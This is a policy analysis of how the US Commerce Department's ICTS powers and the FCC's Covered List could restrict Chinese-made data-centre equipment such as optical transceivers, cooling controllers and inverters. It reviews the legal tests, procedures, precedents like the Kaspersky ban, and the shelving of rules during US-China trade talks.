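Alan Estevez, who then led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the final rule "clarifies and strengthens" the department's authority (BIS, *Commerce Issues Final Rule to Formalize ICTS Program*, 2024). Most of the changes concern procedure, but a few widened the secretary's discretion.

### The legal test

Before the secretary can restrict anything, Commerce has to establish that:

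- there is an ICTS transaction within the scope of the rules
- someone with a certain kind of tie to a foreign adversary designed, developed, made or supplied the technology
- the transaction poses at least one of the three risks in the order

The eCFR definition of ICTS covers hardware, software and services "primarily intended" to process, store, retrieve or communicate information by electronic means. These expressly include photonic means, so equipment that sends data as light qualifies. An ICTS transaction is any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in or use of such technology, including ongoing activities such as managed services, software updates and repairs. "Importation" includes electronic transmission, so a technician in Virginia who downloads firmware from a server in Shenzhen is importing ICTS.

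The scope rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, add some conditions. The transaction must involve a person or property under American jurisdiction, and a foreign country or national must have some interest in the property. The transaction must also have begun, been pending or been completed on or after 19 January 2021. The technology must be integral to something on a long list that includes networking devices, internet-enabled sensors, semiconductors, advanced computing, artificial intelligence and sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, among them energy and information technology.

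An AI data centre falls under several entries on that list. The entry for data hosting and computing covers only services that handle Americans' sensitive personal data, and a site that only trains models might not handle any. But the entry for artificial intelligence has no such condition.

The interim rules covered internet-enabled sensors and home routers only if sales had reached a million units. Commerce removed that threshold in the final version, saying that the number of units sold does not necessarily correspond to the risk. The change matters for data centres because some very important ones could use a specialised sensor that sells only a few thousand units.

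Commerce does not review purchases under a government-industrial security programme, or transactions that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is reviewing or has already reviewed.

A supplier has a sufficient tie to an adversary if it is headquartered in China or has a Chinese owner with the power to decide important matters. Under the rules, a company also counts as the supplier if it operates, maintains, repairs, updates or services the technology. An American-made cooling controller would therefore meet this part of the test if a Chinese contractor maintained its software.

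Commerce explained in the Federal Register that employing Chinese nationals does not by itself bring an American company under the rules. But Commerce can review software that an American company develops together with a firm under Chinese control.

When Commerce judges whether a supplier is tied to a foreign adversary, it may also consider the laws of any adversary country where the supplier has its headquarters or operates, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the review procedures. China's National Intelligence Law can therefore help show that a supplier answers to the Chinese government. Commerce would still have to show the risk separately.

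The secretary decides who is on the list of foreign adversaries. In February 2026 the list included five governments, among them China's, and one individual, the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Hong Kong and Macau counted as part of China. The secretary can add to the list with immediate effect and without asking for public comment.

**The risk.** One of these is enough:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States, at any stage from design to maintenance
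- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy
- any other unacceptable risk to national security or to the security and safety of Americans

The order's wording on sabotage easily covers the concern about data centres, because it mentions the "operation" and "maintenance" of technology as well as its manufacture. Even if it didn't, the catch-all clause at the end would probably cover it.

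Commerce does not define "undue", "unacceptable", "sabotage", "subversion" or "catastrophic". Its rules have an entry for "undue or unacceptable risk", but it only refers back to the three risks in the order. The secretary instead weighs a list of factors, including the technology's capabilities and market share, the adversary's degree of control and its past statements and actions, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and whether anything short of a ban would reduce it.

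None of the factors sets a minimum probability, and the secretary does not need evidence that the supplier has done anything wrong. This is sensible for a danger such as a dormant switch, which would leave no record until someone used it. But it also means two secretaries could properly apply the same rules to the same transceiver and reach opposite conclusions.

### How a case proceeds

The secretary can open a review without prompting or after another agency refers a case. Companies can also volunteer information, and some commenters on the interim rules feared that firms would use this to damage competitors. That fear is reasonable, since EG4, which publicly accused Deye of disabling inverters in 2024, was Deye's competitor. Commerce replied to the commenters that it vets what companies tell it, that the accused can respond to the facts in the case against them, and that false statements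 carry penalties.

Commerce can require anyone to provide information under oath, and it can subpoena witnesses and documents. People rarely mention this part of the power, but it may be the most useful now. Commerce could probably begin the record of installed equipment that Feith wants by asking the hyperscalers which Chinese parts they have and who updates them, without restricting any purchases.

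The formal stages, from the final rule, are as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Commerce investigates and applies the legal test | None |
| Assessment | Commerce sends its written assessment to other agencies | Agencies have 21 days to comment |
| Initial determination | The secretary proposes a ban or conditions and gives the facts behind the proposal | Agencies get at least 21 days' notice before the parties receive it |
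| Reply | The parties dispute the case or offer to reduce the risk | 30 days, plus up to 30 more for good cause |
| Consultation | The secretary seeks the agencies' agreement to a final decision | 14 days, after which the secretary may take silence as agreement |
| Final determination | The secretary bans the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions | 180 days after the parties receive the initial determination, unless the secretary extends it |

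If every waiting period runs in full and nobody gets an extension, these stages take 21 + 21 + 30 + 14 = 86 days. The investigation before them has no time limit, because the 180-day period starts only when Commerce serves its initial determination. The secretary can shorten the process by departing from the normal procedure where following all of it would probably lead to "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security.

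Commerce must consult the departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, the Director of National Intelligence, the General Services Administration and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The list omits the Energy Department, a slight drawback in a case about inverters or transformers, but the secretary can bring in any other agency.

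The secretary may issue an initial determination even if other agencies disagree with the assessment. Those agencies have more influence at the end of the process, when the secretary must seek their agreement. Only officials of deputy secretary rank or higher, or the equivalent, can object at that stage, so a specialist who disagrees must first persuade their own agency's leaders.

The parties' position is fairly weak. Their reply may not exceed 50 pages without permission. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the reply procedures, they can ask for a meeting, but Commerce may refuse. The initial determination contains no classified information, and the parties have no right under the rules to see the evidence the government relied on. A transceiver maker might therefore have to rebut the claim that its firmware is dangerous without seeing the intelligence behind it.

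Commerce can serve its initial determination on the supplier alone if a product has many users whom it can't identify or can't practically notify. This makes sense for a phone app with millions of users. But a handful of hyperscalers would be easy to identify, and they know far more than the supplier about how their networks use a part, so Commerce would do well to notify them even if the rules don't require it.

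Commerce's interim rules referred to choosing the "least restrictive means" of dealing with a risk. Commerce dropped the phrase in 2024, arguing that the executive order does not require it, and the secretary now orders whatever he or she judges necessary. Commerce also declined to create an appeals process, saying that parties can already respond to the initial determination. The secretary can amend or revoke a decision if circumstances change.

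The maximum civil penalty for violating a final determination is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a banned $50 million purchase of transceivers, the maximum would be $100 million. A free firmware update has no transaction value, so the maximum would be the inflation-adjusted $250,000 for each violation. Deliberate violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. People outside the transaction can also face penalties if they knowingly help someone break a ban.

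### How a class rule differs from a company case

A company case ends with a decision about a named supplier. The clearest example is the June 2024 determination on the American subsidiary of Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity firm. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the determination barred the subsidiary from selling its software in the United States or updating software already in use.

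A class rule covers a category of technology from any supplier with the necessary tie to an adversary. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a class rule for connected vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian components. That rule has its own subpart in the regulations, and Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 791* lists its separate provisions on prohibitions, declarations of conformity (in which companies certify that they comply) and general authorisations (standing permissions for some transactions).

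Commerce also uses "class" to mean everything that one supplier sells, which makes the term confusing. Most of its early reviews were about a class in that sense. The Kaspersky decision, for example, applied to a great many sales and updates, all from one corporate group.

A case against Innolight would leave Eoptolink free to take over its sales, and Commerce would have to start a new case. A class rule on transceivers would cover both companies and any Chinese firm that entered the market later. Everyone affected could also comment on a draft of the rule, including data-centre operators who know which substitutes exist, whereas only the parties have a right to reply in a company case.

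Before issuing a class rule, Commerce must decide what counts as a data centre, whether the rule covers transformers with no electronics, and how far down into a server's chips to look. A company case avoids most of these questions because Commerce needs to describe only one firm's products.

A class rule also moves work from the government to buyers. Each buyer has to find out for itself whether its supplier meets the definition, whereas in a company case Commerce establishes that the supplier is Chinese and publishes its name.

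### A Chinese transceiver on order

Suppose an American cloud company has ordered $50 million of optical transceivers from Innolight, and none has shipped yet.

The order is a pending acquisition, and delivery will be an importation. The modules are plainly ICTS because they are designed to communicate data by electronic and photonic means, and they fall under the entry for networking devices. Innolight's interest in the contract satisfies IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest in the property. Its Chinese headquarters ties it to an adversary, wherever it assembles the modules.

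The dispute would be about the risk. Commerce could argue that bad firmware can disable a module, that Innolight writes the firmware, and that Innolight's large market share means many modules could fail at once. Market share is one of the factors in the rules, so Commerce would not have to show that the failure of a single module would matter much.

The cloud company would answer that Innolight can reach a module only through the host, and that the cloud company's own staff decide which updates to install. It could offer mitigation measures, such as testing every update for a fixed period, keeping more spares and using a different maker for each parallel link. These measures would reduce the chance of a mass failure and the damage from one, but they would not reveal a function that the maker had hidden in the module before delivery. Under the rules, a secretary could reasonably allow the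 purchase with these measures, or ban it if the secretary considered a hidden function a serious danger.

Commerce would probably review all of Innolight's American sales or write a class rule for transceivers rather than spend months on one order. It said in the Federal Register in 2024 that it had never delayed or sought to delay a transaction while it investigated, so the modules might well arrive before it reached a decision. If they were already installed and running, the question would be what Commerce could do about them.

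### A Chinese cooling controller already installed

Suppose a data centre installed a Chinese-made cooling controller in 2019, and the maker still sends software updates every few months.

The purchase and the installation ended before 19 January 2021, so neither is open to review. But any update or repair since that date may count as a new transaction, even under an older contract. Commerce gave a similar example in the final rule. If a company signed a general supply agreement before the cut-off and placed a purchase order under it afterwards, the department can review the order. The executive order also applies regardless of earlier contracts, so the data centre could not rely on a ten-year maintenance agreement for protection.

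It is less clear whether a cooling controller is ICTS at all. The definition covers only products "primarily intended" to fulfil or enable the processing or communication of data, and the controller's main purpose is to keep machines cool. Commerce could argue that the controller enables data processing because servers cannot run without cooling, but that reasoning is too broad because it would also make a water pipe ICTS.

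A better argument starts with the controller's software and network connection. They collect, process and send readings, which is information processing in the ordinary sense. The scope list also includes internet-enabled sensors and any device that contains them. On this reading, Commerce can regulate the controller's software, sensors and updates, but has no obvious authority over the pumps and pipes the controller runs. The same reasoning would cover battery management systems and inverters that send data to their makers, but not basic transformers.

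The controller has a clear tie to an adversary because a Chinese company made it and updates it. The risk is that disabling the controller could soon shut down racks, though staff may be able to run the cooling by hand. The data centre's best argument would be that it can disconnect the controller from outside networks and install updates itself after testing them.

If Commerce found the risk undue, it could let the maker continue on condition that an independent American firm examined every update. It could instead forbid the maker's updates, as it did with Kaspersky, which would prevent sabotage through updates but leave later security flaws unfixed. Or it could forbid the controller's use after a certain date, which would force the owner to replace it.

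### Why the power reaches installed equipment

Commerce can ban the use of equipment because the word "use" appears in IEEPA's list of dealings that a president can forbid, in Trump's order, and in the department's definition of an ICTS transaction. Some commenters asked the department to delete the word or restrict it to the delivery of goods and services to consumers. Commerce refused, and left the word undefined to avoid limiting the transactions it could cover. The final rule also lists the "end user" among the parties to a transaction, so a prohibition can bind a data-centre operator that bought its equipment years ago.

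However, IEEPA limits this power by requiring a foreign interest. A Chinese maker clearly has such an interest while goods are on order, but it may have none once the buyer has paid in full and the equipment is running. It usually keeps an interest if it licenses the firmware to the owner or has a contract to maintain the equipment, and Commerce counts an interest "of any nature whatsoever". Commerce's legal basis is therefore strongest where the maker is still involved with the equipment, which is also where the risk of remote disablement tends to be greatest. Commerce would have a weaker claim over a part that the owner bought outright, with no licence, service contract or updates, and a court might reject that claim.

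Conditions on updates are easier to defend than an order to remove the controller. An update from China is a new transaction with a Chinese company, on a known date, for a product that is clearly software. A removal order would depend on a broad reading of "use" and on the maker's continuing interest in a machine that somebody else owns.

### The complaint that the rules are vague

Commerce received 33 comment letters on the interim rules, and most of the comments were requests to clarify its definitions. Many commenters called the terms vague or too broad, and feared that companies would avoid harmless deals in case Commerce later investigated them. Some worried that leaving "ongoing activities" undefined would discourage software updates. That would work against the programme's security purpose, since updates also fix security flaws.

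In the final rule, Commerce defined "dealing in" and "importation" and gave more detail on who counts as being under an adversary's control. It left "acquisition", "transfer", "installation" and "use" to their ordinary meanings. It also declined to define "integral", which it takes to mean important or necessary for the operation of ICTS. Much data-centre equipment meets only one of those two standards. A second temperature sensor, for instance, may be important without being necessary.

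In the analysis that accompanied the final rule, the department estimated that the rules could affect between 268,000 and 4,533,000 firms. The upper figure counts the firms in industries that import significant amounts of goods and services potentially open to review, and about 99.6% of them have fewer than 500 employees. The department put the total cost at between $238 million and $20.3 billion a year. These are not predictions of how many firms it will investigate. But the upper estimate of firms is about seventeen times the lower one, so a small company has little way of knowing whether the rules affect it.

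Commerce defended the rule's broad wording in the Federal Register by arguing that adversaries can enter a supply chain at many points, and that a narrow rule would show them which ones were left uncovered. It added that the wording had not created an undue burden, because in practice it had reviewed only single suppliers whose products were the source of the risk. The argument about evasion is good, but the one about past practice is weaker, because future officials do not have to use their discretion in the same way.

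The complaint about vagueness can be overstated, because a company faces no penalty for buying equipment that Commerce later bans, only for going ahead after the ban or breaking published conditions. The vagueness is mainly a problem for planning. A hyperscaler choosing transceivers for a site it will run for fifteen years cannot find out from Commerce whether it will be able to keep them. The final rule provides none of the licences, advance clearance or advisory opinions that commenters requested, although the executive order expressly allows a licensing procedure. Commenters also asked for examples of the transactions Commerce had in mind, but the department declined, saying that each transaction's risks were too particular to describe in general terms.

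### A list of barred suppliers

A 2021 Lawfare article proposed a list of barred suppliers. Some commenters on the interim rules asked for a similar list modelled on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. An ICTS version would instead name the suppliers from which Americans may not buy.

Commerce did not adopt the idea in the final rule. It said it expected its published decisions to provide guidance. They do, but slowly, because each one follows a full investigation of a single supplier. The department would not need new powers to create a list. Under the order, it can identify companies that an adversary controls, and can treat particular technologies or market participants as categorically included in a ban or excluded from it.

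The main advantage of a list is that buyers can check it. A small data-centre operator can look up a supplier's name in a minute, but it may have no way to find out who holds a dominant minority of the votes in a company in Shenzhen. The government has investigators and intelligence agencies who can, so it makes sense for it to do the work once rather than leave thousands of buyers to try. A list would also make the secretary's decisions more consistent, because anyone could compare the companies on it with those left off.

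But names are easy to change, as Mossad's pager companies showed. A Chinese company on the list could sell through a new subsidiary or put its parts inside another firm's product, and Commerce would always be catching up. Buyers might also treat a supplier's absence from the list as approval, when Commerce had not yet reviewed that supplier.

A list of company names alone would also fit the sabotage risk poorly, because the risk depends on the part as well as its maker. It would bar a company's plain copper cables along with its switches, and barring the cables would add cost without reducing the risk of remote disablement. Commerce could instead list suppliers together with types of equipment, for example one company's battery controllers but not its racks. Each entry would take more work, and the department would have to say publicly which components it considers dangerous, which it has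 not yet done for data centres.

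## What has been restricted so far, and why the data-centre rule stalled

Commerce has not ruled on any data-centre component, but it has used the same power against antivirus software and cars. Those two decisions are the best guide to how it might treat a switch or a cooling controller.

### Kaspersky

The June 2024 ban on the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky was the ICTS office's first final determination, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*. The bureau's *Final Determination* (2024) shows that the case took almost 34 months from referral to ban. The Justice Department referred it in August 2021, Commerce issued a subpoena nine months later, and the commerce secretary signed the ban on 14 June 2024.

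In those published reasons, Commerce relied on who could give Kaspersky orders and what its software could do, and cited no occasion on which Kaspersky had harmed an American customer. Kaspersky designs much of its software in Russia, where the law requires companies to help the security service, and it did not dispute that obligation. Its software runs at the core of a computer's operating system, with access to everything on the machine. Commerce concluded that the Russian government could use this access to steal data or install malware. The government could also have Kaspersky withhold virus updates from chosen customers, which Commerce treated as a form of sabotage.

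Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations, and proposed technical safeguards. Commerce rejected the staffing changes because employees in Russia would keep their access. It rejected the safeguards for customers' data partly because none was "completely effective". A cloud company that offered to test every firmware update from a Chinese supplier could not meet that standard either, since testing can miss things. But the cloud company would have a better case than Kaspersky, because its own staff would control the safeguard.

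Under the ban, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans from 20 July 2024 or send updates to existing customers from 29 September. Commerce did not order anyone to uninstall the software and had little need to, because antivirus software that cannot recognise new viruses soon loses most of its value. A transceiver, however, can run for years on its original firmware. The same order against Innolight would therefore stop sabotage through later updates but leave its modules in place, along with anything already hidden in them.

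Commerce also banned other companies from building Kaspersky's code into their products, because customers would be less likely to know where the code came from. That reasoning would apply equally to a Chinese battery controller inside an American company's cabinet.

### Connected vehicles

The connected-vehicles rule is the closer model for data centres because it restricts a whole category of technology. Commerce asked for public comment on 1 March 2024 and published the final rule on 16 January 2025, less than 11 months later. That was about a third of the time it spent on one antivirus company.

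Commerce began with six vehicle systems. Most of the 57 responses urged it to concentrate on systems that posed a significant risk, according to the Federal Register. Commerce dropped operating systems, driver assistance and battery management, and regrouped the other three systems into two categories. One is the equipment that connects a car to the outside world by cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite signals, and the other is automated-driving software. The rule covers these when a company under Chinese or Russian control designs, makes or supplies them.

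Commerce's two main reasons were that China and Russia can compel their companies to cooperate with the security services, and that the connected parts could let them take data from a car or manipulate it remotely. It also cited the malware that China had placed in American infrastructure in advance. It did not claim that a Chinese supplier had ever taken over a car on an American road.

The software restrictions start with model year 2027 cars, and the hardware restrictions start with model year 2030 cars, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Hardware importers therefore got almost four years' notice. The final rule exempts parts for repairing cars from before model year 2030 and does not require owners to remove anything.

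Companies can ask Commerce for permission to make a transaction that the rule would otherwise forbid. They can also ask whether a planned transaction is allowed, and Commerce has 60 days to answer. The general ICTS rules offer nothing like this, which gives hyperscalers a good reason to favour a class rule.

### What this implies for data centres

Commerce could reuse much of its reasoning. It has already found in one rule that Beijing can compel Chinese companies and that China's earlier intrusions add to the risk from Chinese equipment. Going by these two decisions, it also would not need an example of a Chinese company disabling a data centre.

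It would still have to explain what each component can do, and the two precedents help least with optical transceivers, the component Washington argues about most. Kaspersky's software received frequent updates from abroad and could reach everything on a computer. The restricted car hardware communicates directly with the outside world. An optical transceiver does neither, because every command to it passes through the host. If Commerce applied the car rule's logic to a data centre, it would start with inverters that report to their makers, cellular modules and remotely maintained cooling systems. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) would come soon after, since they accept commands over a network.

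The car rule also suggests that the first draft of a data-centre rule would be too broad. Commerce originally listed battery management systems, then dropped them. A data-centre rule covering every Chinese part with a chip in it would probably attract the same complaints, and the operators complaining would know far better than Commerce which parts matter.

Both precedents leave installed hardware alone, although Commerce's power extends to its use.

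### Drones and trucks

Commerce began work on a drone rule in the last weeks of the Biden administration, asking for comments in a Federal Register notice on 3 January 2025. According to DroneXL (2026), the department was looking at almost everything that makes a drone work, including onboard computers, flight controls, ground stations and data storage. The Trump administration continued the work. Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Sends UAS Supply Chain Security IFR to OMB* (2025) that the White House office that reviews regulations received a draft in early October 2025.

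Commerce then withdrew its proposed restrictions on Chinese-made drones in January 2026. PetaPixel's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Restrictions on Chinese-Made Drones* (2026) names the Chinese makers DJI and Autel as the proposal's main targets. DroneXL reports that a government official told Reuters the withdrawal appeared to be part of a freeze on some actions against China before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for April.

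A more innocent explanation is that a second measure may have seemed unnecessary, because the FCC had added foreign-made drones to its Covered List in December 2025. But the FCC's list applies to new models, while Commerce can also restrict the use and updating of old ones. Commerce also paused other measures at about the same time, which makes the official's explanation more likely.

The connected-vehicles rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as large trucks and buses, because their supply chain is more complicated. Thompson Hine (2025), a law firm, reported that Commerce promised a separate rule for them. Commerce put that rule on its regulatory agenda in 2025 with a target date of September, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm. By February 2026 it was on hold too.

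### The data-centre rule before the freeze

Twice a year, federal agencies publish an agenda of the regulations they are working on. Commerce's agenda shows that it was preparing a data-centre rule well before Trump's AI Action Plan. In July 2024 the agenda included a class rule on "Cloud Computing and Data Center Products and Services", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). The rule was still on the agenda that December, according to the same publication's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

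The next agenda, for spring 2025, added a separate entry called "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers" and another for communications and networking devices generally, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Commerce seems to have split the original project, because the older entry's title now mentioned only cloud computing.

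Commerce has not published the draft, but the agenda contains two hints about it. The first is the word "networking" in the title, which would naturally cover switches and transceivers but not batteries, inverters or cooling. If the title is accurate, Commerce planned a much narrower rule than the Action Plan's goal of keeping adversary technology out of the whole AI stack, and the rule would have missed the equipment whose makers are most likely to have a live connection to it.

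The second hint is that the entry was already at the "final rule stage" when it first appeared. The drone and truck measures were due as interim final rules, which an agency can put into force before it considers public comments, and Commerce may have planned the same for data centres. That would have been faster, but the rule would have taken effect without the kind of prior public comment that helped persuade Commerce to drop three of the six systems from the car rule.

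The trade talks cannot explain all of the delay, because the project was late before the truce with Beijing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the target date for the original cloud and data-centre proposal had slipped from November 2024 to September 2025. (They mistakenly call it an "export control", but it concerns foreign technology coming into the country.)

### How the administration shelved it

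The fullest account of what happened next is Alper's Reuters report of February 2026, which relies mainly on anonymous sources. They said the administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres, along with a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States. It had also put on hold:

- a ban on domestic sales of TP-Link's routers
- a ban on the American internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile
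- a ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses.

Two of the sources said all these measures were originally meant to stop Beijing from stealing sensitive data and positioning itself to sabotage critical infrastructure.

According to the same account, the delay started inside Commerce. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for the programme, "dragged his heels" for much of 2025 and said he needed support from the White House and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In October, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, under which China also promised to delay painful export restrictions on rare earths. Two sources said Commerce's leaders then told staff in the office to "focus on Iran and Russia".

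Alper notes that Iran is not considered as serious a technology threat as China or Russia. The instruction also directed the office back to Russia, the home of Kaspersky, its first and best-known target.

In January 2026 Commerce removed the head of the office. Two sources said her replacement would be Katelyn Christ, a political appointee who had worked there before. One of them thought Christ could revive some of the measures if relations with China soured after the April summit. That suggests the measures were still available and that their timing depended more on diplomacy than on new evidence about the equipment.

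Commerce said it was actively using its powers to "address national security risks from foreign technology" and would continue to do so. It did not comment on the instruction to staff, and neither the department nor Kessler responded to the description of his role. The White House did not answer questions about why the measures were on hold.

The main claim fits the public record. Commerce had withdrawn the drone rule a month earlier, and the target dates for the data-centre and truck rules had passed without either appearing. But some of the detail about Kessler may be slanted, because it comes from anonymous officials who lost an internal argument and have a reason to make the winners look bad.

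The former Trump officials Feith and Pottinger criticised the freeze. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator now at the Asia Society Policy Institute, was less surprised. She told Alper that China had made clear that "stabilisation" meant no more restrictive technology measures, and that its hold over rare earths "ties the president's hands".

Cutler's explanation seems right to me about the timing, but it leaves out the slow progress before October. The rule had already missed its deadline and the under secretary responsible for it was in no hurry, so it was easy to give up.

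### How the FCC's route works

While Commerce waited, the FCC kept adding products to its Covered List. The Secure Networks Act of 2020 requires it to list equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security. Mondaq explains that the FCC must rely on certain outside bodies, named in the act, to determine that risk. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 prevents the FCC from authorising what is on the list.

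At first most entries named companies, such as Huawei for telecoms equipment and Hikvision for cameras. From December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) lists four so far:

- drones
- consumer-grade routers
- power inverters that interact with the utility grid
- advanced robots.

The FCC's category entries apply based on where a product was made, whereas Commerce's test is who controls the supplier. The entries therefore cover an inverter that a German company makes in Germany, even though no foreign adversary is involved. Axios expected the inverter and robot bans to hit China hardest, but their wording doesn't name China, which may make such bans easier to issue during a truce.

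A manufacturer can avoid the ban by getting a conditional approval from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) or the Department of Homeland Security. It has to commit to a plan for moving production of the product to the United States and disclose where each component comes from. The disclosure helps security because it reveals Chinese controllers inside other companies' products. The production requirement is mainly industrial policy, since an inverter made in Texas can still take its updates from Shenzhen, and updates are the most important route for remote disablement.

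The bans also don't apply to models the FCC has already approved. Manufacturers can keep importing and selling them, and owners can keep using them. Each model has to stay identical to the approved version, but every time the FCC has listed a new category, it has issued a blanket waiver for certain software and firmware updates. A Chinese maker of an approved inverter can therefore keep sending these updates to American customers.

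Waivers for hardware are rarer. On 22 October 2026 the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to make certain hardware changes to automated vehicles in its factories, the first such waiver for robots. The changes are confidential, so other companies cannot tell what else the FCC might allow.

Only one of the four categories clearly matters to data centres. It covers inverters that interact with the grid, so it might not cover an inverter in a backup power unit, depending on the design.

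### Chips inside other companies' products

A product sold under an American brand can contain a Huawei chip. On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted a rule against this, which took effect on 13 October. The FCC now refuses to authorise products that contain a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the Covered List, if that company could not itself have got approval for the finished product.

The definition is very broad. It covers any component that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, even if it doesn't transmit by radio. Even a simple modern microcontroller far exceeds that rate. Mondaq's examples include microprocessors, cellular chipsets, motor controllers and optical transceivers. Wiring, connectors, metal cases and basic battery cells without digital management are exempt. These exemptions roughly separate parts with code from parts without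 it, so the FCC has largely avoided treating a copper cable like a switch.

The list of companies is much narrower than the list of components. The rule applies only to makers named on the Covered List and their subsidiaries and affiliates. It does not cover a company merely because it makes foreign routers or inverters. The rule can therefore block a new American-branded switch for containing a Huawei chip, but not for containing a transceiver from an unlisted Chinese company. The Pentagon has put Zhongji Innolight on its own list of Chinese military-backed companies, but the rule does not use that list.

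The FCC soon used the new rule against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. But Huawei's 2023 filing of its subsidiaries did not mention HiSilicon, and according to Legal 500, no complete list exists of the companies whose components trigger the ban. HiSilicon is well known, so a manufacturer should recognise it anyway, but an obscure affiliate that makes pump controllers would be harder to spot.

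For now, applicants only have to attest that their products comply. The FCC has asked for comments on whether to require a full list of each product's hardware and software, which would make false or careless attestations easier to catch. The rule does not affect existing authorisations.

In October 2026 the FCC also decided to stop recognising test laboratories in mainland China from 1 December 2028, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026). Manufacturers that rely on those laboratories for certification will have to test elsewhere, which could delay Chinese suppliers and raise their costs. Products certified before the deadline keep their authorisation.

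### The draft ban on Chinese transceivers

None of these measures deals with the Chinese companies that dominate optical transceivers. On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models. Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year, and it would take effect on publication (Gulf Times, *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, 2026). Reuters' sources said the FCC could still change or drop it.

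Executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had joined Microsoft in lobbying White House officials against the measure earlier in the year, which raised doubts about whether it would survive. But on 18 November Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the ban was going ahead (*Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). The same people said a change of mood in the administration could still stop it. That was still the position in late November.

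The reported reasons for this progress have little to do with whether the firmware in Innolight's transceivers is dangerous. Reuters attributes the progress partly to an uproar over reports linking Nvidia's chief executive to an alleged Chinese spy, which renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line on Chinese technology. A White House official would not discuss the measure, but said that recent FCC bans had brought billions of dollars of investment and thousands of jobs to American manufacturing.

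A ban on new models would have little effect at first, because operators could presumably keep buying approved modules, as they can with other products on the Covered List. The effect would grow as operators moved to faster models.

Reuters names only the FCC as the drafter and reports no role for Commerce. Commerce could still supply the legal trigger for a listing, because the Secure Networks Act allows the FCC to rely on a Commerce determination under Executive Order 13873. The FCC could also proceed without Commerce by relying on a finding from another national security agency.

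### Is a wider ban coming?

Some accounts in August described a much broader plan. The Yeshiva World, citing Reuters, reported that the administration was drafting measures against Chinese data-centre equipment in critical infrastructure and federal facilities. The products under review supposedly included cooling fans, power meters, chips and fibre-optic equipment, even when assembled outside China.

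The Reuters reports carried by Gulf Times and AsiaOne and *US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban* (Li, 2026) describe only new optical transceivers. The wider claim could reflect a discussion among officials, or it could come from confusing the transceiver draft with another measure, such as the August order on grid equipment. I would treat it as unconfirmed until a document or a named official supports it.

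A ban on fans would be a strange priority anyway, given how little a saboteur could do with one.

### Commerce and the FCC compared

| | Commerce's ICTS power | The FCC's Covered List |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | IEEPA, through Executive Order 13873 | Secure Networks Act and Secure Equipment Act |
| Who judges the risk | The commerce secretary, after consulting other agencies | Outside bodies named in the Secure Networks Act |
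| Equipment reached | Hardware, software and services with a tie to a foreign adversary | Equipment that needs FCC authorisation, which includes most electronics |
| New models or installed base | Both, though the legal basis is weaker for equipment that the owner has fully paid for | New models only |
| Speed | Almost 34 months for Kaspersky, and under 11 for the car rule, plus up to four years' notice | Four product categories in about eight months |
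| Exemptions | Individual permissions, conditions, and repair parts in the car rule | Conditional approvals tied to American production, and waivers |
| Independence from trade talks | Poor, since the administration shelved several measures after the October 2025 truce | Better so far, but the White House can still intervene |

The last row needs some caution because Trump could probably trade away the transceiver measure by making sure that no agency issued the risk determination. The agencies that supply the FCC's determinations answer to him, and the technology companies took their objections to the White House, presumably because they thought it could stop the ban. However, the transceiver draft survived Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, and Reuters calls the FCC a "notable exception" to Trump's softer approach to China.

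The FCC can act quickly, but it cannot use the Covered List to make a data centre disconnect an old inverter from its maker. Commerce probably can, but the administration put its China work on hold.

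## What restrictions would cost, and what could be done instead

Optical transceivers are the best part to use for measuring the cost of a restriction, because analysts have published far more figures on them than on any other Chinese part in American data centres. The figures differ between analysts, though, and newspapers often mix them up.

### What the market shares measure

The most common claim, that China has about two thirds of the market, is based on the number of modules supplied. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese makers supply nearly two thirds of the world's modules but earn only about 60% of the revenue. If both estimates are right, the average Chinese module brings in about three quarters as much revenue as the average module from elsewhere. Either Chinese makers charge less or they sell more of the slower, cheaper models.

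TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects Chinese makers to have a lower share, about 56%, of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026, according to I-Connect007. A Tom's Hardware headline incorrectly called this China's "global market share".

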